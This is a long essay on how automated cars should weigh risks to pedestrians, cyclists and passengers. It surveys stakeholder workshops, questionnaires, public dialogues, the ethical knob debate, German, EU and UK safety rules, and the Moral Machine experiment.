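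The groups received one driving problem. A car is travelling towards a crosswalk in a 25 mph zone and is 100 feet away. A pedestrian stands at the edge, with a 20% probability of stepping out. What should the car do? The groups had California's crosswalk law, stopping distances and injury curves to hand. They first discussed the problem in their own way for 15 minutes and then worked through five steps:

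1. List everyone the design affects, aiming for at least 20 stakeholders.
2. Pick three to five of them and write down their goals, such as crossing the street, and their values, such as mobility.
3. Describe tensions between these values. The pedestrian and the passenger both value mobility, for instance, and neither can have all of it.
4. Try to resolve a tension. A group can dissolve it so that both sides get what they want (a footbridge), find a compromise that gives each side something, or trade one value off against the other.
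5. Sketch some solutions and present one to the other groups.

The fourth step gives workshops their main advantage over questionnaires. Suppose the car can only brake or carry on, and there is a 20% probability that a pedestrian will step out. By the threshold formula, the car should brake if failing to brake for someone who steps out is more than four times as bad as braking for someone who doesn't. Designers could use a survey to get that ratio. In a workshop, participants can also reject both options and propose a third, such as easing off early, which delays the passenger by a second or two and leaves more time to see what the pedestrian does.

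Participants liked the method and said they could use parts of it at work. They also found it hard to say what a stakeholder's values were, and wanted a rule for choosing which stakeholders to focus on. Their lists were much longer than in the opening discussion, but this is weak evidence of better thinking because the first step told them to name at least 20. Millar and colleagues had no comparison group and reported opinions of the method rather than the quality of the solutions.

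The engineers also supplied the pedestrian's values themselves. One remarked that real stakeholders might give a surprising answer, and might then behave differently from what they had said. The workshop usefully trained designers to think about other people, but it didn't inform or consult pedestrians.

### A questionnaire that respondents can extend

Gros and colleagues asked people outside a design team. Although their study was a questionnaire, it asked for reasons and let respondents add to the list of things a car should consider. The researchers recruited 100 participants on campus, 73 aged 18 to 24 and the rest 25 to 34, and paid each €10.

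The researchers took their starting list from moral psychology and medical ethics, which also deals with harm, cost and fairness when not everyone can be saved. The 11 "starting attributes" they count are the features they built scenarios around, such as a pedestrian's profession or disability, while respondents rated ten broader attributes. Each feature appeared in a critical scenario, where serious harm was likely, and a non-critical one resembling ordinary driving. In one critical scenario, an empty car's brakes fail as a supermarket cashier and a lawyer are crossing the road.

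After each scenario, participants rated how relevant every attribute was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"), and explained their answers. When several scenarios involved the same attribute, the researchers kept its highest average rating, because they wanted to know whether the attribute was ever relevant.

| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm* | 4.61 | 3.91 |
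| Psychological harm* | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Pedestrian's moral responsibility | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings (priority for people who have lived less long) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action* | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Lottery (choosing at random) | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Self-preservation (avoiding damage to the car)* | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
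| Social utility (priority by social status) | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Asterisks mark the four attributes whose relevance differed significantly between the two kinds of scenario in Gros and colleagues' study. Harm mattered more when lives were at stake, while the law and the condition of the car mattered less. Fair innings and arrival time also had p-values just under 0.03, but with ten comparisons, a few p-values that low can easily arise by chance.

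Participants' explanations were more informative than their choices alone. Many said they wanted to protect people with disabilities because such people are less able to move out of the way. Others reasoned that killing someone with a family would cause more psychological harm because more people would grieve.

About half the participants thought the list of attributes was incomplete, and their suggestions led to two new ones, environmental harm and energy efficiency. The most common suggestion was that the car should consider its surroundings, such as a city centre or an empty country road. The researchers turned this into a category for damage to nature, animals and property. A follow-up conversation could have established whether participants meant such damage or were thinking of the number of people nearby.

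The participants were consulted, and the list changed as a result, but they had no say in how a car would use it. Gros and colleagues leave the decision to keep or drop an attribute to the legislator.

### The goal function and its missing weights

The attributes are meant to feed an ethical goal function, a formula that scores the possible outcomes of a car's actions. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

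U(x) = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(Aᵢ(x)), summed over all attributes i

Here x is a state of the world that an action might cause, and Aᵢ(x) is the level of attribute i in that state, such as the amount of physical harm. The function uᵢ turns that level into a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. The car would choose the action that leads to the highest total. Since the terms are separate, an engineer can later show which attribute determined the car's choice, and a legislator can change a weight if society's values change.

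The study supplies candidates for the list of attributes but not the weights or utility functions, and the relevance ratings can't replace them. In critical scenarios, physical harm scored 4.61 and arrival time 1.99, a ratio of 2.3. Ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most a factor of five, but Chan and colleagues' participants rated some mistakes as hundreds of thousands of times as bad as others.

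Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may have to change when a situation becomes critical, but their results are also compatible with fixed weights. For example, injuring someone could have a weight of 100 and wrecking the car a weight of 1. In an empty car park, every manoeuvre has an injury risk close to zero, so the choice depends on possible damage to the car. When the brakes fail near a pedestrian, one manoeuvre may carry a 50% chance of injury, an expected harm of 50, while another wrecks the car, a harm of 1. The weights are the same in both cases, but people asked how relevant the car's condition is would rate it high in the car park and low when the brakes fail. To tell changed weights from changed stakes, researchers would have to ask people how much of one attribute they would give up for another in both kinds of situation.

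### Cyclists whom a car passes too closely

Respondents can add an attribute to a list only if they think of it. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose prompting people with situations in which values are likely to clash, and using a computer to search for those situations. They illustrate their five-step method with the example of cyclists who feel intimidated when an automated car overtakes them.

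1. Developers make rough assumptions about what stakeholders value. To bring conflicts to the surface, they can assume at first that the car cares only weakly about cyclists' comfort.
2. They build a simple model of the encounter, which specifies the goals, beliefs and possible actions of both car and cyclist. The car's beliefs include what it takes to be a safe passing distance.
3. They run simulations, or a systematic search through the states the model can reach, to find conflicts. The search might turn up an overtaking manoeuvre that is legal and that the car considers safe, but that still makes the cyclist uncomfortable.
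4. They show such scenes to cyclists, varying details such as the light and the road surface, and discuss them.
5. They correct the model and the assumed values, then search again, until the results match what stakeholders expect.

In the example, the discussion shows that splashing water, noise and obstruction matter as well as distance. A questionnaire asking cyclists only for a minimum distance in metres would have missed these other concerns, and a car that kept that distance might still have splashed them.

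The model also helps developers decide what to change. They could improve the car's beliefs by teaching it to recognise signs that a cyclist is uncomfortable, restrict its actions by ruling out close overtaking, or alter its goals by making a short journey time less important. After the car goes into service, cyclists could report bad encounters, and developers could compare the reports with the car's logs. This works only if the car recorded the relevant facts, because developers can't use a log of speed and distance to explain a complaint about a puddle.

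Rakow and colleagues proposed this method but ran no trial with cyclists, so the splashing water illustrates what the method might find and is not a result. The computer search can find only conflicts that the developers' model is able to represent. If the model didn't include water, the search would miss the splashing, so in the first round the problem would have to come up in the conversation. In a trial, the cyclists would be consulted repeatedly, but the developers would still decide when the model was good enough.

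### Whether and where people want the cars

Each of these methods starts after someone has decided to build the car. When members of the public can set more of the agenda, they also ask what the vehicles are for and where they should be allowed.

In *The social perspective on policy towards local shared autonomous vehicle services (LSAVS)*, Paddeu, Shergold and Parkhurst describe a co-design workshop held in Bristol in March 2018. Sixty people watched videos of small shared shuttles, then moved between tables in groups of six to choose locations, plan routes and lay out cabins. At the end, teams competed to design a complete service. Experts were present to answer questions.

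The participants wanted shuttles that would help people with poor access to transport, at a price they could afford. They expected safety closer to that of aviation or rail than to that of road traffic. They disagreed most sharply about sharing rides with strangers. Some suggested that passengers should be able to see who was already on board, or even veto a fellow passenger. Others objected that passengers could use this power to exclude people. One team avoided the problem by designing a shuttle for people travelling to the same event. A survey about willingness to share a ride would probably have missed both the proposal and the objection to it.

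The researchers then interviewed 23 people who had ridden in a prototype shuttle at a retirement village, and collected views from 33 riders and 23 passers-by at a London park. The shuttles went no faster than 5 mph and had a safety attendant on board. Most people liked them, but many attached conditions. In the park, ten interviewees thought the shuttles should be mainly for people with reduced mobility, and some worried that they would replace walking and cycling. Two young cyclists didn't want them in the park at all, but didn't mind them at an airport. Paddeu and colleagues report that the trials largely confirmed the workshop's themes, but some of that agreement resulted from the study's design, because they had used those themes to design the trial questions.

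The UK government commissioned a larger public dialogue on self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* reports that participants attended an introductory evening, a full day on which they experienced the technology and defined what they would accept, and a half-day on barriers and solutions. This sequence gives people time to learn and change their minds. But the dialogue's purpose was less open, since the department presents public trust in its foreword as a condition for obtaining the technology's full benefits, and so assumes that the technology should go ahead.

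In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), who were involved in two large dialogues, criticise the usual model, in which people learn about the technology, come to accept it and then use it. The model treats people as future users rather than as citizens, and assumes that everyone already knows what the technology will be. Citizens can ask whether their city should have self-driving cars at all, as well as how the cars should brake. In *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*, Stilgoe also points out that developers test the cars on public roads, so people who never ride in them are already taking part in the tests.

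Surveys can also ask open questions. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analyses free-text answers from 4,860 people in Britain and 1,890 in the United States. Respondents described what came to mind when they thought of self-driving vehicles, and why developers should or should not build them. They wrote about safety most, and mentioned fears more often than hopes. This weakens the general case against questionnaires, since a well-timed survey with open questions can let people challenge the whole project. But the answers averaged 27 words, and nobody could ask the respondents what they meant.

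### Small groups and the people missing from them

Sixteen people from industry, 100 young people on a campus and 60 volunteers in Bristol can't represent everyone a car might hit. Two-thirds of the Bristol group were men. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be biased, and think this bias may help to explain why social status counted for less in their study than in the Moral Machine.

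How large and representative the group needs to be depends on its purpose. One cyclist is enough to discover that splashing water is a problem, but researchers need a large, representative sample to find out how many cyclists care and how much delay the public would accept to prevent it. Liao and Muller similarly suggest starting with open-ended stories that participants complete, which show the range of values involved, and then moving to well-defined scenarios that researchers can test on more people.

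Even for discovery, it matters who takes part. At the retirement village, one elderly resident worried about how the shuttles would deal with people using walking frames, wheelchairs and scooters, and another thought that quiet electric vehicles would endanger older people. A campus sample with nobody over 34 might not have raised either point. In a small group, variety therefore matters more than matching the population.

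People may also think more about others' needs when those others are sitting at the same table, which Paddeu and colleagues count as an advantage of co-design. However, *Public values in the socio-technical construction of autonomous vehicle futures* (2023) reviews arguments that aiming for consensus puts people under pressure to conform, gives influential speakers control of the agenda and can silence minorities. A more modest aim is for participants to recognise each other's values as legitimate while still disagreeing about which should come first. The Bristol argument over vetoing passengers would then be a result worth reporting, even if the organisers did not settle it.

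### Participation that changes nothing

None of these projects let the public share in a decision about a real vehicle. The Bristol participants designed whole services, but Paddeu and colleagues do not describe any operator that was required to build one. Critics can reasonably suspect that some exercises exist to make people feel heard. Stilgoe and Cohen are more hopeful, concluding that dialogue can help shift established ideas about both the technology and the public, but only if policymakers are open to changing course.

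Organisers have good reason to consult small groups without giving them the final say. Such groups work well for finding values, but sixty volunteers have no mandate to decide how a car treats everyone else. That doesn't justify ignoring them. Organisers can state at the start which decisions are still open, and afterwards publish what they changed and what they rejected, with reasons, so participants can judge whether their time made a difference. A formal government consultation is another option, with its own rules about who must reply to whom.

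### From a workshop's words to a controller's parameters

The software that steers and brakes a car can't act on the word "comfort". *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* recommends a hierarchy in which designers translate a value into norms, and the norms into design requirements. For a cyclist, the value might be comfort, the norm that a car shouldn't pass closely on a wet road, and the requirement a minimum gap of two metres when the surface is wet. Cyclists in a workshop could supply the value and the norm, but they may have no opinion on whether the gap should be two metres or two and a half. An engineer who picks the figure also decides how long the car will wait behind a cyclist on a narrow street.

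Translating a value into a requirement is easiest when the requirement is yes or no. Deleting health data after a ride, for example, follows fairly directly from a concern about privacy. Quantities are harder to set because a value implies a direction but not an amount. Rakow and colleagues meet this difficulty when they ask how often a car may depart from a value before it counts as misaligned. As a stopgap, they suggest rules such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance driven, though the figure of half doesn't follow from the value itself.

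Designers can narrow the gap by taking a provisional number back to the participants. Cyclists who can't choose between two distances on paper may have a clear preference after seeing both in a simulator, and Gros and colleagues plan to move their study into virtual reality. Engineers can also skip the verbal stage and train a controller on people's comparisons between drives, but they then lose the participants' reasons, which made the workshop worthwhile.

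One value expressed in the shuttle trials did correspond to a specific speed. Participants wanted the vehicles to help people who have difficulty walking, without tempting everyone else to stop walking. Paddeu and colleagues noticed that the trial speed of 5 mph already had this effect, and suggested that policymakers might keep shuttles from competing with bicycles on speed. They expected commercial operators wouldn't like the idea.

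## The case for leaving the choice to the owner or to the law

Surveys and workshops can show designers what people care about, but they don't give anyone the authority to decide how a car should behave. One proposal would give that authority to the car's owner, who would choose its moral settings much as drivers now choose how to drive. A rival proposal would give it to legislators, advised by experts, who would write rules for every car.

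### The tunnel problem

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar describes a car carrying one person along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road and trips in front of the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger.

Millar's main question was who should decide the outcome of the tunnel problem. He argued that the problem has no obviously correct answer, so a designer who programs one into every car imposes a moral view on its passengers. He wrote that the problem is effectively an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and medicine leaves those decisions to the individual. Patients with cancer decide whether to have chemotherapy, and dying patients decide whether doctors should attempt resuscitation. Doctors who impose treatment without consent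 act paternalistically, even if they mean well, and Millar thought the same of designers who fix the outcome at the tunnel.

Under his proposal, a very old driver could choose to die rather than kill a child, and someone else could choose to stay on course. Only some settings would need the owner's input, just as doctors need explicit consent only for serious enough decisions, and designers would have to work out which ones.

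People disagree about the tunnel. When Robohub polled its readers, 64% wanted the car to continue and kill the child, and 36% wanted it to swerve. Almost half found the choice easy, so the split doesn't just reflect hesitation.

But disagreement doesn't prove there is no right answer. On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the philosopher Roger Crisp pointed out that Millar accepts some limits, since he would not let an owner buy a car that swerves only to avoid males. If some answers are wrong, perhaps one is right and nobody knows which. Crisp thought this uncertainty might be a better reason to let individuals choose within a range.

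But uncertainty can also favour one setting. Some people would condemn a driver who hits the child, while few would condemn one who swerves and dies. A driver who wants to minimise the chance of acting wrongly should therefore swerve, and Crisp suggested that, other things equal, cars should do the same. A reader replied that few people would approve of forcing somebody to make this sacrifice. This supports Millar's view, because if dying for the child is admirable only when the person chooses it, a manufacturer can't make that choice for them.

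### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagined a control that lets a car's owner choose between three settings. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside, in egoistic mode it always does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimises deaths. Chan and colleagues gave two of their cost matrices similar names, but those matrices changed what the car reported seeing rather than what it did.

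The main argument for the knob is legal. Suppose a human driver, who did nothing to cause the danger, can survive only by staying on course and killing several pedestrians. Many people would blame the driver, but Contissa and colleagues think the driver might avoid punishment under the defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who causes harm to escape serious danger. A programmer who wrote the same choice into a car was never in danger, and the researchers think no legal system would accept the programmer's choice. If the passenger sets the knob, the decision is made by the person whose life is at stake, who may be able to use the defence. The law then doesn't have to rank the lives. When the only people at risk are outside the car, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

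One difficulty with this argument is that the defence normally requires a present danger, and an owner who turns a knob in the garage faces none. Contissa and colleagues answer that the passenger's life is at stake when the car acts, and that the passenger foresaw this when choosing the setting. A court might accept that, but it would be excusing a standing policy rather than a reaction made in fear.

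Real crashes involve probabilities, so the researchers also describe a knob that turns continuously. Write x for the weight on the passenger's life and 1 − x for the weight on an outsider's. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability p, and staying on course would kill the outsider with probability q, the car swerves when

x · p < (1 − x) · q.

An owner who sets x at 0.6 values their own life 1.5 times as much as a stranger's. If p is 50% and q is 90%, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.36, so the car swerves. If q is 70%, the right side drops to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although a car with equal weights would still swerve.

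An owner could turn the knob much further, valuing their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's. The car would then kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the owner a 2% risk of death, even though swerving would kill nobody in 98 cases out of 100. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would excuse this. They expect insurers to charge selfish owners more, and they want regulators or courts to limit how selfish a setting may be. A manufacturer whose knob allowed settings beyond the legal limit would share the liability.

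Somebody still has to choose a rule for the impartial setting. In another example from Contissa and colleagues, staying on course kills one pedestrian with a probability of 90%, while swerving exposes three passers-by to a 60% risk each. Minimising expected deaths means staying on course, at 0.9 deaths against 1.8. Under a rule that the philosopher Derek Leben based on John Rawls's theory of justice, the car would instead minimise the highest risk faced by any one person, so it would swerve, because 60% is less than 90%. Contissa and colleagues find that hard to accept. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be would face an average risk of 45% if the car swerved and 22.5% if it stayed on course. An owner who turned the knob to "impartial" might not know which rule the designer had used.

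### What people approve of and what they would buy

The most influential evidence on owners' choices comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016. It reports six online surveys of 1,928 US participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Most questions were about a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

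| Participants | What they judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 182 | Killing one passenger rather than ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral |
| 451 | Killing the passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved only one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | Likelihood of buying, with a family member on board | Median 50 for a car that protects passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
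| 267 | Points out of 100 for a car that kills its passenger to save ten | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for their own |
| 376 | Agreement with a law enforcing the sacrifice | Average below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario |
| 393 | Likelihood of buying, with and without such regulation | Median 59 without regulation, 21 with it |

People admired the car that minimises deaths and wanted others to have it, but preferred one that protects its passengers for themselves. Even when they imagined a family member in the car with them, they rated sacrificing the passengers to minimise deaths as moral on average, though less so than when they imagined riding alone. They were also more willing to have the law impose this sacrifice on an algorithm than on a human driver, but still did not support such a law.

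These answers concern imaginary purchases, and the respondents were not a representative sample. Each scenario specified who would die, and a car that buyers know will kill them in a specified situation is harder to sell than one that slightly changes their risk. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected opinion at the start of a new debate and might not last. Later experiments varied the viewpoint from which people answered.

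Contissa and colleagues hope that people will accept automated cars more readily if they can choose the settings, and the figures give this some support, since participants preferred the unregulated car. But the figures also suggest how owners would use the knob, which is the main objection to it.

### Why free choice can leave everyone worse off

Suppose everybody in a town both rides in automated cars and walks. When all the cars are impartial, each person's risk of dying in traffic is 10 in a million a year. Switching one's own car to a protective setting lowers that risk by 1, but if everyone else switches, their cars raise it by 3. With these invented figures, a person's yearly risk per million is:

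| Own car | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else protective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial | 10 | 13 |
| Protective | 9 | 12 |

Each person is safer with the protective setting, whatever the neighbours do. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up at 12 instead of 10. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Gogoll and Müller argued for a mandatory setting on the same basis in 2016. As Contissa and colleagues summarise the argument, a compulsory rule that minimises the risk of harm is in people's considered interest, even though each of them would be tempted to opt out.

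The example assumes that everyone walks the same amount. Someone who goes everywhere by car would escape most of the extra danger and might gain from free choice, while someone who never rides in a car would bear that danger and get nothing in return. In a real town, then, free choice would also shift risk from people in cars to people on foot.

A mandatory setting isn't certain to save lives either. If buyers reject regulated cars, more people will go on driving themselves, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that this could cause more deaths than the regulation prevents. The setting matters only in the rare cases where somebody will be hurt whatever the car does, whereas the number of automated cars affects every kind of crash. This is a good reason to avoid a law that openly requires cars to sacrifice their buyers. It is a weaker reason to avoid regulating ordinary driving, such as how much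 room a car must leave when passing a cyclist, because the survey didn't cover that.

### The people who never consented

Informed consent gives patients authority over risks to their own bodies, and a patient who refuses chemotherapy doesn't endanger anyone else. In the tunnel case, the owner's decision may kill a child who did not consent, and whose parents would probably have chosen differently. Another commenter on Practical Ethics offered a closer medical comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it.

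The same commenter gave an example from ordinary driving, in which manufacturers find that driving at 80% of the speed limit would prevent almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but make journeys take 25% longer. If owners could override the lower speed, many would, as human drivers already take risks to save time. This case involves no tragic choice, and the consent argument looks even weaker because the owner gains a few minutes while other people bear most of the risk.

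Part of Millar's case still holds, because an owner who asks the car to protect outsiders more than the law requires, and accepts extra risk in return, is making a decision mainly about their own safety. A legislator could set a minimum level of protection for outsiders and let owners go above it. The owner would need to be travelling alone, though, since a child in the back seat hasn't consented to the extra risk.

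The proposal also fits private cars better than robotaxis. The owner of a robotaxi is usually a company, so leaving the choice to owners would give it back to the industry. An operator could ask each rider for a setting at the start of a trip, but pedestrians would then face cars that behaved differently from one ride to the next.

### Germany's ban on offsetting victims

Legislators can set rules for every car at once, and they answer to voters who are pedestrians as well as those who ride in cars. Germany was early to consider what such rules should contain. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, published 20 rules. A former constitutional court judge chaired the 14-member commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of the national automobile club. No member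 represented an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists.

Four of the rules bear directly on which mistakes a car should risk:

- **Rule 2** puts the protection of individuals first and allows the state to license automated cars only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause.
- **Rule 5** concerns prevention. Designers should keep dilemmas from arising, through defensive driving that poses "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users".
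- **Rule 7** applies when a collision is unavoidable. The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- **Rule 9** forbids cars to distinguish between people by age, gender or physical condition, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

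Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows programming that reduces the number of injuries. These may seem to conflict, since a car programmed this way will sometimes hit one person and spare several. For the commission, offsetting means sacrificing particular people to save others, which Germany's constitutional court ruled out in 2006 when it struck down a law that allowed hijacked aircraft to be shot down. As a commission member explained in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the passengers on such a plane are real people whom the authorities can identify. A programmer who writes a general rule in advance doesn't know who its victims will be.

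The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk. Before anyone knows who will be harmed, the programme is in everybody's interest, including that of the people it later harms. However, the commission sets a strict condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

That condition is hard to meet when a setting moves risk from one group to another. Imagine two programs with the following yearly deaths per million people:

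| | Pedestrians | Passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers | 20 | 20 |
| Program A | 10 | 10 |
| Program B | 4 | 12 |

Both programs pass rule 2, because both are safer than human driving. Program A lowers everyone's risk equally, so it fits the reasoning behind rule 9. Program B is better for vulnerable road users, as rule 5 requires, and if the two groups are the same size it also causes fewer deaths overall. But switching from A to B raises passenger deaths by two per million. The rules don't determine which program a carmaker should choose, and a confusion cost involves this kind of choice.

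The commission did not solve the tunnel problem either. It discussed a similar case, with children playing on a hillside road, and shared Millar's worry that letting a programmer decide takes a life-or-death choice away from the individual. It held that car users have no duty to give up their lives for others, but also that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Under Rule 8, therefore, genuine dilemmas cannot be programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. The members also did not fully agree on cases where the car can save only some of several people already in danger. They leaned towards losing as few lives as possible and asked for more research.

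### Europe's recommendations on sharing risk

Three years later, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) presented 20 recommendations from an expert group that advised the European Commission. The group's chair, Bonnefon, had worked on the surveys about sacrificing passengers. The group accepted that regulators may be unable to specify what a car should do in an unavoidable crash, and proposed that they look instead at how the car distributes risk throughout its driving.

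For example, a car that moves half a metre further from a cyclist while overtaking gives the cyclist more room but brings its own passenger closer to oncoming traffic. Nobody is hurt on most such occasions, but over millions of them the usual gap affects how many cyclists and how many passengers die. The group believes that a car's behaviour in a crash can count as ethical if it follows from this continuous distribution of risk and the car is designed to improve road safety and equality between categories of road user.

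The recommendations also allow regulators to require different behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, to give them the same level of protection as other road users. This goes beyond the German commission's call for equal reductions, because people who start in more danger would need a larger reduction to reach the same level. It also gives regulators a clearer direction than "as little risk as possible", but they would still have to define equality. If a cyclist travels at 15 km/h and a car at 45 km/h, equal risk per hour means the cyclist faces three times as much risk per kilometre.

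The group's recommendation on user choice concerns the agreements people accept when they use a car service, and has little to do with an ethical knob. The group asked for alternatives to "take-it-or-leave-it" consent. For the public as a whole, it recommended better education about data and algorithms, so that people can question or refuse the services. It also recommended continual public deliberation about the move to driverless transport. It thus left the basic framework to law and expert advice, but did not want experts to settle the matter permanently.

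### Britain's draft safety principles

Great Britain has put part of its answer into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles, have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and report each year on how automated vehicles perform against it. The statement must aim to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes the roads safer than they would otherwise be.

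The government published ten draft principles for consultation on 17 June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent human driver, which the department considers higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Most of the principles describe good driving in general terms, such as obeying the Highway Code, responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. Under Principle 6, which covers the distribution of risk, vehicles should seek to minimise risk to their occupants and to other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Under Principle 7, they should be considerate towards people at greater risk, including pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people.

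Many different cars could satisfy principle 6. The department cites research by Waymo in which its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A car with 82% fewer for pedestrians and 92% fewer for cyclists would not increase either group's risk either, so the principle gives no reason to prefer one car to the other.

Some people had suggested a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce statistically meaningful results, local collision records are unreliable, and collision figures arrive too late to help with authorisation. These are sound objections to a crash target, but they apply much less to a rule about the software itself. An inspector could check, before the car is ever driven, how heavily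 its program weighs failing to detect a pedestrian against stopping needlessly.

### Who answered, and what they could change

The department had gathered views before writing the draft. Its summary of responses to the 2025 call for evidence lists 80 submissions, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, 9 insurers, 7 trade bodies and 7 vehicle or technology developers. No disability group made a submission, although many respondents worried that the cars might fail to recognise wheelchair users. Of the 59 respondents who answered a question about an equality and fairness principle, 85% wanted one.

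The 2026 consultation was open to anyone, and the department told people that they didn't need technical expertise. Respondents could argue for a different safety standard, object to any of the principles or propose new wording, but they could not change the two aims in the Act. None of the 36 questions was specifically about how a car should weigh a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's, though respondents could raise the matter when answering one about whether the draft protected all road users sufficiently.

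The earlier rounds give some idea of how much influence such answers have. The department organised the draft principles around the behaviours that respondents, and participants in six workshops it had commissioned, listed when describing careful driving. But a number of respondents had called the careful and competent standard too low for machines that don't get tired. The department kept it, arguing that nobody had defined a higher one and that going beyond international rules would delay the cars and their benefits. In the terms used for workshops, this was consultation rather than shared decision-making.

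The consultation closed on 9 September, the deadline given in the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. By early December 2026 the government had published neither a response nor a final text. The principles are due to go to Parliament in 2027, according to Musa's *UK government unveils 10 draft safety principles for self-driving vehicle authorization* (2026).

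Leaving the choice to the law also raises the question of which level of government should make it. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes a section on who decides whether autonomous vehicles may operate in the city. Central government, rather than the city's transport authority, currently sets the timetable. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Wolmar (2026) welcomed the committee's call for more local democratic accountability.

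### The number that the rules leave out

A car poses the least risk to pedestrians when it stays parked, so "as little risk as possible" must mean as little as possible without giving up too much speed, comfort or convenience. The phrase doesn't specify how much is too much, and neither does "disproportionate" in the British draft.

The gap matters when an engineer has to set R, how many times worse it is to miss a person than to raise a false alarm. One manufacturer could choose 10 and another 1,000, and both could sincerely call their cars careful. At a 2% probability of a person ahead, only the second manufacturer's car would react.

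A legislator can reply that the law has never given human drivers a numerical ratio for weighing one kind of mistake against another. Examiners and courts apply general standards case by case, and can consider circumstances that no statute foresaw. A precise ratio in an Act of Parliament might soon be out of date, or might suit one manufacturer's sensors and not another's. This is a reasonable defence of general principles, but an engineer, unlike a human driver, has to write down a ratio in advance or accept the default of treating all mistakes as equal. That choice then applies to every car that runs the software.

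Regulators could fill the gap without putting a figure in the statute. Britain's driving test agency has already adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. Examiners who decide when a car is too hesitant or too bold will in effect be judging the trade-off. Germany's rule 12 suggests a more open method, in which guidance on programming is public and an independent body reviews it. If that guidance included the ratios, pedestrians could at least find out what value of R the cars on their street use, and object to it.

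## Whose answers count and how they are combined

A regulator who wanted the public to choose R would have to decide whom to ask and how to combine their different answers into one number. The largest collection of public judgments about automated cars comes from the Moral Machine, a website that presented crash dilemmas as a game. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

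### What the Moral Machine asked and found

Each visitor saw two pictures of a car whose brakes had suddenly failed, one showing what would happen if it stayed on course and the other if it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. The 20 possible characters included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

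A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 compared characters by gender, age, fitness, social status, species or number, with two for each. The site also randomly varied whether the characters were pedestrians or passengers, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing. This randomisation let the researchers estimate the effect of one factor while the others averaged out.

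They measured each effect as a difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing the younger characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the older ones. Since one group always survives, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weaker still.

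Awad and colleagues compared the average preferences of 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the others, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster.

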